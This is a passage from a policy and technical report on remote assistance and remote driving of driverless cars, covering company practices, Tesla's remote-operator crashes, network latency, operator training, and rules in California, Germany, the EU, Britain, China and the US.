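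6. The operator stops the car and hands it back. The ADS works out where it is, checks its sensors and accepts or refuses the task.

Handing control back to the ADS can fail if a message gets lost, because the operator may believe the ADS is driving while the ADS is still waiting for the operator. The car should keep its brakes on until both the operator and the ADS have confirmed the change. Tesla told Markey that direct control is always limited in duration, but did not explain how its ADS takes over again.

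The operator also has to decide whether to return control to the ADS. A car that only needed help getting past a dumpster can continue its trip, but one with a failed sensor should stay parked until a field crew arrives. If the car was stuck in a dead end, someone has to close that street on its map, or it may plan the same route again.

### What each company allows

| Company | Can a remote operator move the vehicle directly? | Limits or safeguards |
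|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Yes, after other measures have failed | Operators take control at 2 mph or less and can drive at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | An operator can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder | 2 mph, a short distance and fixed steering angles |
| Aurora | No | The truck's design rules out remote steering, braking and acceleration |
| May Mobility | No | Agents have no access to the vehicle's controls |
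| Motional | No | The ADS cannot give up its driving authority |
| Nuro | No | The ADS is the only driver in driverless mode |
| Zoox | No | Staff give guidance, and the ADS decides how to carry it out |

The companies gave these positions in February and March 2026. At that time, nobody had used Waymo's tool outside training. Waymo built the tool for high-speed roads, but now has little use for it there because it paused freeway driving in November. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas before the pause.

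The difference between 2 and 10 mph matters little over a short distance. A car moving 15 metres onto the shoulder needs about 17 seconds at 2 mph and just over three at 10 mph. Driving 200 metres along an alley takes almost four minutes at 2 mph but about 45 seconds at 10 mph. Tesla's higher cap is therefore useful mainly for longer recoveries, in which the operator has more to steer around.

### Five crashes under remote control

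Tesla has reported five crashes in which a remote operator was driving. The first two became public only in May 2026, when the company stopped redacting the descriptions in its crash reports to NHTSA.

| Date | City | What happened | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | The operator turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | The operator hit a temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
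| May 2026 | Houston | While leaving a dead end, the car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | The operator tried to pass between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and hit the SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | The operator hit a dumpster in an alley | About 1 mph |

A safety monitor was in the car in the first two crashes but did not prevent them. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The three later crashes caused only property damage. The two fastest crashes happened before Tesla told Markey about its 10 mph cap, but both were at or below that speed.

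Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*, notes that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, which is unavoidable because the data consist of crash reports. Five crashes would mean that one takeover in ten ended in a crash if Tesla's operators had taken over 50 times, but only one in 1,000 if they had taken over 5,000 times. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) acknowledges that nobody outside the company can calculate the rate, because Tesla does not disclose how often operators intervene.

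*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles of driverless service through September, including three while remote operators were driving. If remote driving had the same crash rate per mile as the whole service, operators would have driven about an eighth of the distance, or 250,000 miles. At 10 mph or less, that would have taken at least 25,000 hours.

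That is far too much for a last resort in a fleet that had about 26 active cars in three cities around June, according to Electrek. Remote driving almost certainly leads to more crashes per mile than Tesla's automation. This does not prove that the operators drive badly, because they take over in narrow places where the automation cannot continue. Their recent crashes were also milder than a typical road collision.

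Motorhead searched more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 and found none that described a remote operator driving at the time of a crash. This supports the companies' statements that they do not drive remotely, but it does not show that their way of freeing stuck cars is better overall, because a car that waits 20 minutes for a crew may block a street without causing a crash.

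The reports are also hard to search. According to Motorhead, Tesla marked a remote operator in the relevant field in only three of the five reports and recorded its automation as engaged in all five. Anyone who relied on these fields would miss two of the crashes and might blame the software for the other three.

### Where the delay comes from

A remote driver's command reaches the wheels only after several delays. The times below are invented but plausible for a good connection.

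| Stage | Time | Distance covered at 10 mph |
|---|---|---|
| The car captures and compresses the video | 60 ms | 0.3 m |
| The network carries it to the operator | 120 ms | 0.5 m |
| The workstation decodes and displays it | 40 ms | 0.2 m |
| The operator notices a hazard and reacts | 1,000 ms | 4.5 m |
| The network carries the command back | 80 ms | 0.4 m |
| The brakes or steering respond | 100 ms | 0.4 m |

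Not counting the person's reaction time, the round trip takes 400 ms. A car travels 1.8 metres in that time at 10 mph and 5.4 metres at 30 mph. A faster network would shorten only half of this delay, because the other half comes from processing the video and moving the brakes or steering.

The operator's reaction takes longer than everything else combined, but a driver in the car needs time to react too. The delay comes on top. With a one-second reaction and braking at 5 m/s², the total stopping distances are:

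| Speed | Round-trip delay | Reaction | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.4 m | 0.9 m | 0.1 m | 1.3 m |
| 10 mph | 1.8 m | 4.5 m | 2.0 m | 8.3 m |
| 30 mph | 5.4 m | 13.4 m | 18.0 m | 36.8 m |

At 2 mph, the car stops within about the length of a bicycle. At 10 mph, it needs almost two car lengths, which is often more room than an operator has in an alley or a queue of stopped traffic.

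Even very slow driving leaves little margin in a tight gap. At the 0.4 mph reported in Dallas, a car moves about 7 cm during the 400 ms delay and another 18 cm while the operator reacts. If the SUV was 20 cm away when the operator could first have noticed the danger, the operator was already too late to stop the car.

### The delays companies report

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected these one-way figures:

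| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms (median) | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Tesla's missing figure matters most, because it is the only company in the table whose operators drive.

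The figures may not measure the same thing. Waymo counts the time it takes to send a piece of information between the car and the agent, which could leave out some of the video processing. Motional's two directions differ by 220 ms, probably because video contains far more data than an agent's reply. Doubling a one-way figure to estimate the round trip can therefore be misleading. Motional's round trip takes about 380 ms, but doubling its slower direction would give 600 ms.

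Waymo told Markey that physical distance matters much less than the path through the network, noting that its US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. Markey's office replied that the longer delay from the Philippines undermines this claim. Distance adds little delay within the US but accounts for much of the extra delay from the Philippines. Signals travel through optical fibre at roughly 200,000 km a second, so 1,000 miles adds only about 8 ms. The roughly 11,000 km between Manila and San Francisco adds at least 55 ms, more than half of the 100 ms difference between Waymo's US and Philippine centres.

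### How delay affects driving

Markey's office cites a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, *Teleoperation: the holy grail to solve problems of automated driving?*, for the finding that a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. The office adds that neither research nor a federal standard has established what latency is dangerous for remote assistance.

A single limit of 300 ms is too simple a basis for rules, because a car travels 27 cm in that time at 2 mph but 4 metres at 30 mph. The office also compares the limit with the companies' one-way delays without specifying whether the limit itself is one-way. If it covers the round trip, a delay of 150 ms in each direction would reach it before the car's brakes add any delay.

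Delay slows braking and also makes steering harder. Suppose an operator turns the wheel slightly to move away from a wall. The picture does not change at first, so the operator turns further. Both movements then take effect, and the car swings out too far. By the time the operator sees this and turns back, the car needs a larger correction. An operator can avoid this by making a small movement, stopping and waiting for the picture to update, which is practical at walking pace but not in moving traffic.

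An operator can learn to start each turn a little early if the delay is a steady 400 ms, but if it varies between 200 and 600 ms, the right moment keeps changing. At 10 mph, the car could be up to 0.9 metres ahead of or behind the position the operator expects. Software can hold back the faster pictures so that all of them arrive 600 ms late, which makes the car more predictable but increases the average delay. That may be worthwhile at 2 mph, where the car travels only 18 cm in an extra 200 ms, but it is much less attractive at 30 mph.

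### What the operator cannot see or feel

In a narrow alley, the corners and sides of the car are most likely to hit something. The rear wheels also cut inside the path of the front wheels on a turn, so a car can scrape a pole that its front has already passed. Side and rear cameras can show these problems and a forward view can't, but the operator has to divide attention among several pictures. DLR's fog experiment compared camera views for deciding when to turn left, a task too different from squeezing past a dumpster to show which view is best in an alley.

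A person in the driver's seat also gets information from the car's movement. In Houston, they would probably have felt the car tilt as it left the road for the grassy slope. They might still have hit the hidden stump, but they would have had a reason to stop before reaching it. A remote operator's chair stays level, so they have to notice the slope on a screen, where it can be hard to see.

A display could show the car's tilt and any wheel slip, or the operator's seat could vibrate when a wheel leaves the pavement. A simpler option would be for the car to stop automatically whenever its tilt or the resistance to its wheels changes unexpectedly, and prompt the operator to look again. This would interrupt some harmless moves over kerbs and potholes, but interruptions are acceptable during a recovery at walking pace.

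### Ways to reduce the risk

A predictive display draws an outline of the car where it will be when the operator's next command takes effect. The simplest version uses:

distance ahead = speed × round-trip delay

At 10 mph with a 400 ms delay, the outline appears 1.8 metres ahead of the car's position in the video. When the car turns, the software also has to rotate the outline and curve its path. The operator can then steer the outline past the dumpster instead of guessing how far the car has moved.

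A display can predict the car's own position well because the software knows its speed and steering angle. Predictions of where other people will be are much less reliable. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 60 cm in 400 ms, and may stop or turn in that time. Drawing the pedestrian at a single predicted point can make a guess look like an observation, so the display should instead mark the area the pedestrian could reach.

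The operator can avoid steering in real time by drawing a path for the ADS to follow, as remote assistants already do. A half-second delay then hardly matters if the obstacles are stationary.

An operator can't move the car by drawing a path if the software doesn't know where the car is or refuses to drive through a gap. Waymo's tool is a compromise for one such situation, letting the operator start a short movement but not steer freely. Electrek seems too generous in writing that the tool fits the Houston case almost exactly. Fixed steering angles may be enough to get from a lane onto the shoulder beside it, but getting out of a dead end requires choosing a route and perhaps turning the car around.

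On-board collision checks are the most useful protection during direct control because they avoid the network delay. If the car in Dallas had detected that it was about to touch the SUV, it could have stopped within about 2 cm, assuming a 0.1-second response and gentle braking. The remote operator in the same example needed about 25 cm.

These checks may also have caused the car to get stuck. If the ADS requires half a metre of clearance and the gap leaves only 30 cm on each side, an operator who must obey the same limit cannot help. A better rule would reduce the required clearance during remote driving to, say, 10 cm, but never allow contact, except with objects such as tall grass. Tesla says that all remote actions happen within a "carefully validated safety envelope", but it has not explained whether that includes automatic braking for obstacles. Unlike the stump, the fence, barricade,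 SUV and dumpster were not hidden, so Tesla's checks either missed them, allowed contact or were not active.

### Clearing the road or adding a danger?

Remote driving is most justified when a car is blocking something important. Suppose a takeover clears a lane 20 minutes before a crew could arrive, but has a one-in-20 chance of causing $3,000 of damage, for an expected damage of $150. If 60 drivers would otherwise lose ten minutes each, the takeover saves ten hours, worth $200 at $20 an hour. The time saved would be worth far more if one of them were driving an ambulance. In an empty alley at night, where the car is delaying no one, the operator should leave it there and send someone.

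Lambert reports that the cars in Dallas and Austin had no passengers when they crashed in August. Waiting would not have delayed anyone on board, and the concrete mixer in Dallas might eventually have left. But the cars may have been blocking other people, and Tesla has not published how long they had been there or why the operators moved them.

A low speed limit reduces the force of an impact but does not protect someone who is already under the car. The Cruise robotaxi averaged about 2 mph while it dragged the woman in San Francisco, so neither Tesla's 10 mph cap nor Waymo's 2 mph limit removes the need to check that no one is under the car before moving it.

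Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the companies' distinction between advice and driving matters less than they suggest, and asks whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. This is a better test than counting remote-driving crashes, because it would also cover a remote assistant's wrong answer about a school bus, or an ambulance stuck behind a car that nobody could move. The distinction still matters for security, since an attacker can do different things with a tool for giving advice than with one for driving.

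Interiano argues that neither Aurora's staff nor outsiders can remotely control its trucks, because the design does not allow remote steering, braking or acceleration. Leaving out these functions is the strongest protection against their misuse, but it does not protect against someone who can change the truck's software. It also means Aurora cannot remotely drive a stranded truck.

Companies use several layers of security to protect the connection between people and vehicles. Tesla and Waymo require a hardware device as well as a password, and encrypt the connection. Zoox uses a private wireless network, and May Mobility monitors its communications around the clock. Most of this information comes from the companies themselves, although Waymo says the independent audit of its remote assistance programme also covered cybersecurity.

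Encryption stops an outsider from reading or changing commands on their way to the car. It does not stop a malicious employee, or malware on a workstation that has already logged in. To guard against these, the car should run software that the workstation cannot change, which enforces the speed cap and lets direct control begin only when the car is stationary. An intruder could then still move a car onto a railway crossing at walking pace, but could not take over one travelling at 60 mph.

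The number of cars an intruder could control matters even more than their speed. A real operator can drive only one car at a time, so a company has no reason to let one account control several. It can also limit how many cars across the fleet accept direct control at once. If a company with 1,000 cars normally has two under direct control, a limit of ten allows for a busy hour but keeps an intruder from moving hundreds. During a blackout, the same limit would slow the recovery of stranded cars, so raising it should require two people.

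## What do the rules demand of fleet operators and their staff?

Most rules for remote staff depend on whether a person drives the vehicle or only advises it. They are stricter for remote drivers, although a wrong answer from an assistant can also put people in danger. The main rules are at different stages:

| Place | In force in December 2026 | Planned or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| California | The DMV's April 2026 rules | SB 1246, a state law that takes effect in July 2028 |
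| United States (federal) | Crash reporting to NHTSA | Bills on stoppages, emergencies and state powers |
| Germany | A 2021 law on technical supervision and a regulation on remote driving from December 2025 | The remote driving regulation is a five-year trial |
| European Union | Regulation 2022/1426 on approving automated vehicles | – |
| Britain | The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, in part | Full licensing of operators, planned for the second half of 2027 |
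| China | National guidelines and city permits | A mandatory safety standard, in draft in June 2026 |

### Who must be on duty?

California requires a company to describe to the DMV how it assigns requests for help and how it decides how many agents to have available, but does not set a ratio of vehicles to staff. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1 Article 3.8* applies this duty to commercial fleets as well as test vehicles.

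Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The law will go further by requiring companies to have enough remote staff to "immediately respond to all calls or incidents" in which someone requests their support, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). The only exception is a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's control.

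No team can guarantee this if "immediately" means without any wait. In the invented fleet of 3,000 cars, 4% of requests still had to wait when 25 agents were on duty, and a blackout could overwhelm even 70 agents. The DMV or a court will have to decide how many seconds count as immediate. The law is less strict about network capacity, which only has to cover the largest number of simultaneous sessions the company plans for, so a company that plans for a small surge can buy less capacity.

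The law also gives cities no power to seek penalties when remote staff are slow. Its main sanction is that the DMV may not renew or expand a robotaxi company's permit unless the company certifies that it complies.

Under SB 1246, a company must send a field worker, called a local incident technician, immediately after a crash or blockage, or when an emergency official asks. Cities can seek penalties if a company breaks the rules on these technicians. The DMV has until July 2028 to adopt guidelines on how soon they should arrive. In *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, the senator's office describes a driverless car that got stuck near a grass fire outside Redwood City in August 2025. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it.

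If a shared fault disables many cars, the company will also have to tell local emergency dispatchers where the cars are. During the San Francisco blackout, city staff had to call Waymo themselves.

In December 2023, guidelines from China's Ministry of Transport set a minimum of one remote safety officer for every three fully automated taxis, a rule that regulators have since relaxed, according to Human Progress. An inspector can easily check a fixed ratio, but it requires the same staffing for a car that needs help once a week as for one that needs it every hour.

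Germany and Britain instead make a particular party responsible. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must make sure a technical supervisor carries out the legal duties. Britain's 2024 Act provides for a licensed operator on journeys with nobody in charge inside the vehicle. The operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. Until the full scheme begins, the government plans to use permits for pilot passenger services.

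### What licences and training do staff need?

California DMV sets these requirements:

| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Individual state permit | Yes | No |
| Driving licence | Held for at least three years, for the right type of vehicle | Valid licence |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | Not checked |
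| Training | The ADS, the tools and when to involve someone else | The same |
| Certification | For each driving task | For each type of request |
| Fatigue | The company must describe how it assesses and reduces the risk | No specific requirement |

The California DMV originally proposed permits for assistants too. It says it dropped the proposal after companies argued that assistants do not perform the driving task. It also accepted that individual permits would be a burden because these staff change jobs often.

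If using Waymo's 2 mph nudge tool counts as remote driving, the staff who use it in California need permits and good driving records. The DMV's form for reporting stalled cars has separate entries for a car "driven by the remote driver" and one "moved by command issued by the remote assistant". This suggests that an assistant may move a car by command, but the form does not define how much steering control a command may include.

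The rules also leave gaps on working hours. The California State Assembly explains that remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour period, while remote drivers of other vehicles have no limit, though taxi drivers must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving in a day. The DMV's rules set no limit for assistants, even those who support trucks, and so would not prevent Aurora's 12-hour shifts.

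Germany puts more weight on technical education. Its technical supervisors need a degree or a technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering, as well as a driving licence and training. An engineering background may help them interpret a fault code, but there is little reason to expect it to help them recognise a school bus that is picking up children.

A clean driving record is a similarly weak test for assistants because it does not measure how well someone judges a scene on a screen. A direct test would show candidates recorded scenes and count their wrong answers. California requires companies to assess their staff but does not set a pass mark.

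Germany regulates remote driving separately, under the StVFernLV, which took effect on 1 December 2025 and covers vehicles that a person drives from a control station. That person has the legal duties of a driver. EU Regulation 2022/1426 defines a "remote intervention operator", who may help an automated vehicle but may not drive it. The regulation covers the approval of the vehicle and its automation, and leaves driving licences to national law. Tesla's operators would not fit neatly into either role, because they first advise a car and then sometimes drive it.

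### Where may they work?

Remote staff for California's fleets can currently work abroad. The California State Assembly reports that the DMV accepts foreign driving licences for this work. From July 2028, remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid for driving in California, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026).

The location rule does not cover remote assistants, so it will not stop Waymo from using assistants in the Philippines. This is odd because the law's opening findings call for everyone who provides "remote input" to be in the country, to avoid longer delays. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticised an earlier, broader version of the bill for imposing the same requirements, including a California licence, on remote drivers and assistants despite the large differences between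 their tasks.

Restricting where remote assistants work is also a poor substitute for limiting delay. Senator Markey's office (2026) found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with assistants overseas, yet Motional reported a longer delay from its vehicles than Waymo did for its assistants in the Philippines. The companies may measure delay differently, so the law should define the measurement and set a limit for each task.

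Keeping staff in the country may have other benefits. American investigators can more easily summon a witness who lives in the United States, although Cruise's investigators failed to interview two operators in Arizona. The rule may also protect jobs. SEIU California, a trade union organisation, sponsored the bill, and the bill's findings mention transport workers who lose their jobs to automation.

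### What must companies record and report?

California used to require companies to report disengagements, which occur when a test driver takes over or the automation switches off. The reports came once a year and covered only testing. California DMV dropped them because they mixed routine and precautionary takeovers with real failures. Two invented companies illustrate the problem:

| In 100,000 test miles | Company A | Company B |
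|---|---|---|
| Precautionary takeovers | 95 | 10 |
| Takeovers after a system failure | 5 | 10 |
| Total disengagements | 100 | 20 |

Company B appears five times better by the old measure, although its system failed twice as often. A company could also improve its figures by telling its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which might make testing more dangerous.

Companies that test with a driver on board now report system failures each month. A failure counts if a malfunction or degradation keeps the ADS from driving reliably and the test driver takes over in response. The report gives the time, place and cause of each failure, such as construction, bad weather or a lost connection, in language a non-technical reader can understand.

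The new measure may miss errors of judgement. No part of Uber's software in Tempe was broken, but its design kept it from recognising a pedestrian. If the safety driver had braked in time, Uber might have argued that nothing had malfunctioned. The old reports would have counted the takeover but not distinguished it from harmless ones. The companies had pushed for the change, so the DMV should check how narrowly they interpret "failure".

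Driverless vehicles need a different measure because nobody on board can take over. Since late August 2026, companies have had to file monthly reports on vehicle immobilizations, meaning stops in a travel lane after which someone had to retrieve or drive the car. Each entry contains:

| Subject | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| Time and place | Date, time, coordinates and speed limit |
| Vehicle | Its identification number |
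| Duration | Minutes until a person drove it, at the scene or remotely |
| Earlier attempts | Whether the ADS, remote assistance or something else tried to move it |
| Removal | Who drove it, or whether an assistant's command or a tow truck moved it |
| Obstruction | Whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or station, disrupted an emergency scene or stood on rail tracks |
| Other cars | Whether another of the company's cars was also immobilized in a lane within 50 metres |

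The 50-metre limit makes a fleet-wide failure harder to recognise. If 100 cars stopped at the same moment but far apart, as they might in an outage like the one in Wuhan, the company could answer "no" for every car. The DMV would have to compare the times to find the pattern. The duration is also unclear for a towed car, since nobody drives it away.

The form's biggest omission for a study of human oversight is what the remote staff did. It has no field for when the car requested help, how long an agent took to answer or what the agent advised. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the control centre was too busy or answered at once but could not solve the problem.

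Germany's 2021 law requires the vehicle's keeper to store data whenever a technical supervisor intervenes, as well as after crashes and near misses. The data include the commands the vehicle received, the network delay and the available bandwidth. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can collect these data, but the law does not require it to publish each case. EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers to report safety-critical events to the authorities.

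From July 2028, California's SB 1246 will require companies to send the DMV quarterly records of how fast their field crews arrived and how they dealt with blockages, crashes and fleet-wide failures. The DMV will publish summary statistics for each company, including how long field crews take. The law does not require companies to record remote assistants' response times.

### Who answers for a mistake?

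Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company if a remote assistant wrongly tells a robotaxi to pass a school bus. The notice carries no set penalty and the assistant gets no points on their licence, whereas a human driver who illegally passes a school bus can get a fine and points.

After a traffic stop, the officer usually leaves the notice in the car with its registration papers. The company then has 72 hours to send it to the California DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. The California State Assembly points out that the police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department may not know if a company fails to forward a notice. For violations outside a traffic stop, the DMV does require the officer to send a copy.

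SB 1246 will let courts impose civil penalties when a city or county sues. A company could pay up to $5,000 each time it breaks the rules on field crews and fleet-wide failures, and up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes.

The 30 minutes start when an official requests a technician, not when the car stops. During the San Francisco blackout, one city employee waited on hold for 53 minutes. In such a case, a company might argue that the period had not started because nobody had received the request. Officials will be able to reduce this problem by also using the car's voice link, but the DMV could solve it more reliably by starting the 30 minutes at the first attempted call.

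None of these penalties is for wrong advice itself. A company may have to pay damages if an assistant's wrong advice causes a crash, but it faces no specific fine if the advice harms nobody.

In Germany, a vehicle's keeper generally has to compensate people the vehicle injures, even if the keeper was not at fault. The keeper's insurance must also cover the technical supervisor. Under Britain's Act, an authorised company is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and the licensed operator is responsible for oversight. It can be a crime for companies and managers to withhold safety information. In Shenzhen, a Chinese city with its own law on automated vehicles, the owner or manager must pay when a driverless car is at fault in a crash, but can then seek the money from the manufacturer if the car was defective.

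For remote assistance, it is usually better to hold the company responsible than the individual agent. The company writes the prompts, chooses the camera views and decides how quickly agents should answer. An agent who misreads a confusing question has little power to improve it. Personal penalties make more sense when an agent is reckless, for example by ignoring a request while watching a film, or when a remote driver directly controls the vehicle.

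China's response to the Wuhan outage also affected companies that did not cause it. The authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi permits, as Gioino reported, and resumed in July, according to San Vicente. A freeze limits new risks while officials investigate, but it also holds back companies whose vehicles do not share the fault, and it does not by itself fix the cars already on the road. The draft safety standard addresses that problem more directly by requiring the ADS to respond reasonably when remote assistance fails.

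### The companies' objections

The companies mainly argue that the vehicle does the driving, so rules written for drivers do not fit people who advise it. This argument is convincing when applied to rules on driving records and to a strict limit on delay, since delay matters much less for advice than for steering.

It is less convincing as an argument against other rules. An air traffic controller does not fly the aircraft, but still needs training, rest and a licence for that job. Rules should similarly require assistants to be tested on the work they do, especially recognising hazards and knowing when to answer "Cannot tell".

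Companies also argue that figures on staffing and requests are trade secrets. Such figures could help a competitor estimate a company's costs and how often its software needs help. The California DMV lets companies redact confidential business information if they justify the redactions, and the public may then see only the redacted version.

Regulators can protect most of this information without hiding how well the service works. For example, they could publish the wait times for the slowest 1% of requests and how often the vehicle followed a wrong answer, without revealing the number of agents. Publishing the figures after a three-month delay would make them less useful to competitors while hardly affecting their value for judging safety.

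### What does the federal government require?

In the United States, states license drivers and the federal government regulates vehicle design. Neither role clearly covers remote assistants. The main federal reporting duty for automated vehicles is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes. California now uses the same format and would still require the reports if the federal government stopped requiring them, according to the California State Assembly. Under the federal order, a remote assistant's wrong answer or a long wait for an assistant can go unreported if it causes no crash.

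At the end of March 2026, Senator Markey urged NHTSA to investigate remote assistance. His office also announced that he was working on a bill to set standards for where assistants work, the maximum connection delay, the qualifications assistants need and what companies must report. According to his office's investigation report, Markey wants much stricter safeguards for vehicles with no safety driver than for those that still have one.

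Markey had already introduced a separate bill in January, the AV Safety Data Act, which would make companies report their mileage, unplanned stoppages and injuries, according to Senator Markey's office (2026). Mileage is essential for comparing fleets. A company with 200 stoppages in 10 million miles has more stoppages than one with 100 in 1 million, but its rate is only 20 per million miles, compared with 100.

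In July, Congressman Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would set national standards for emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). NHTSA has also acted without new legislation, through its July warning about first responders and its review of Waymo's school bus recall.

Smart Cities Dive describes another proposal, a draft House bill that would stop states from regulating automated vehicles whose makers have filed a safety case with NHTSA. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough. The draft might still allow state rules for vehicles in use. If it became law, courts might have to decide whether a rule about control centre staff regulates the vehicle or its use.

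California's own rules may also face a challenge. The law firm Covington reported in May that the California Teamsters, a union of drivers and other workers, had promised legal action. Covington also noted that the state's reporting requirements overlap with federal ones, which means extra work for companies but gives California data it can use when deciding on permits.

### What can standards and audits show?

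Companies also follow voluntary guidance. In 2023, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group linked to SAE, published a best practice for remote assistance that covers topics such as the assistant's role, training and the connection to the vehicle. BSI Flex 1887, from Britain's national standards body, gives guidance on human factors in remote operation, including the operator's workload and workplace. Its provisions are recommendations, so a company can follow it without having to meet a set threshold.

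Voluntary standards can shape the law. After industry comments, the DMV changed its definitions of "remote assistant" and "remote driver" to match J3016. This gives companies and regulators a common vocabulary, but it also brings the standard's unclear cases, such as Waymo's nudge, into the law.

TÜV SÜD's 2025 audit compared Waymo's remote assistance with the consortium's best practice, and Waymo reports that its programme conformed. An audit like this can show that a company has a training course, certifies its agents and has a procedure for handling mistakes. An outside auditor can also inspect documents that the company would not publish.

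In January 2026, after the audit, a Waymo agent gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. Even a well-run process can produce wrong answers, so this error does not prove that the audit was careless or the training poor. The successful audit also does not show that such errors are rare.

An auditor who samples past requests could easily miss them. If agents answer one request in 1,000 wrongly, a random sample of 100 answers has only about a 10% chance of containing even one error:

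1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

Auditors would measure accuracy more directly if they planted several thousand test scenes. They should include many rare but dangerous scenes, such as school buses and people lying near the car, and report the results for each type, because an average over all requests would hide a high error rate on school buses among thousands of correct answers about dirty seats.
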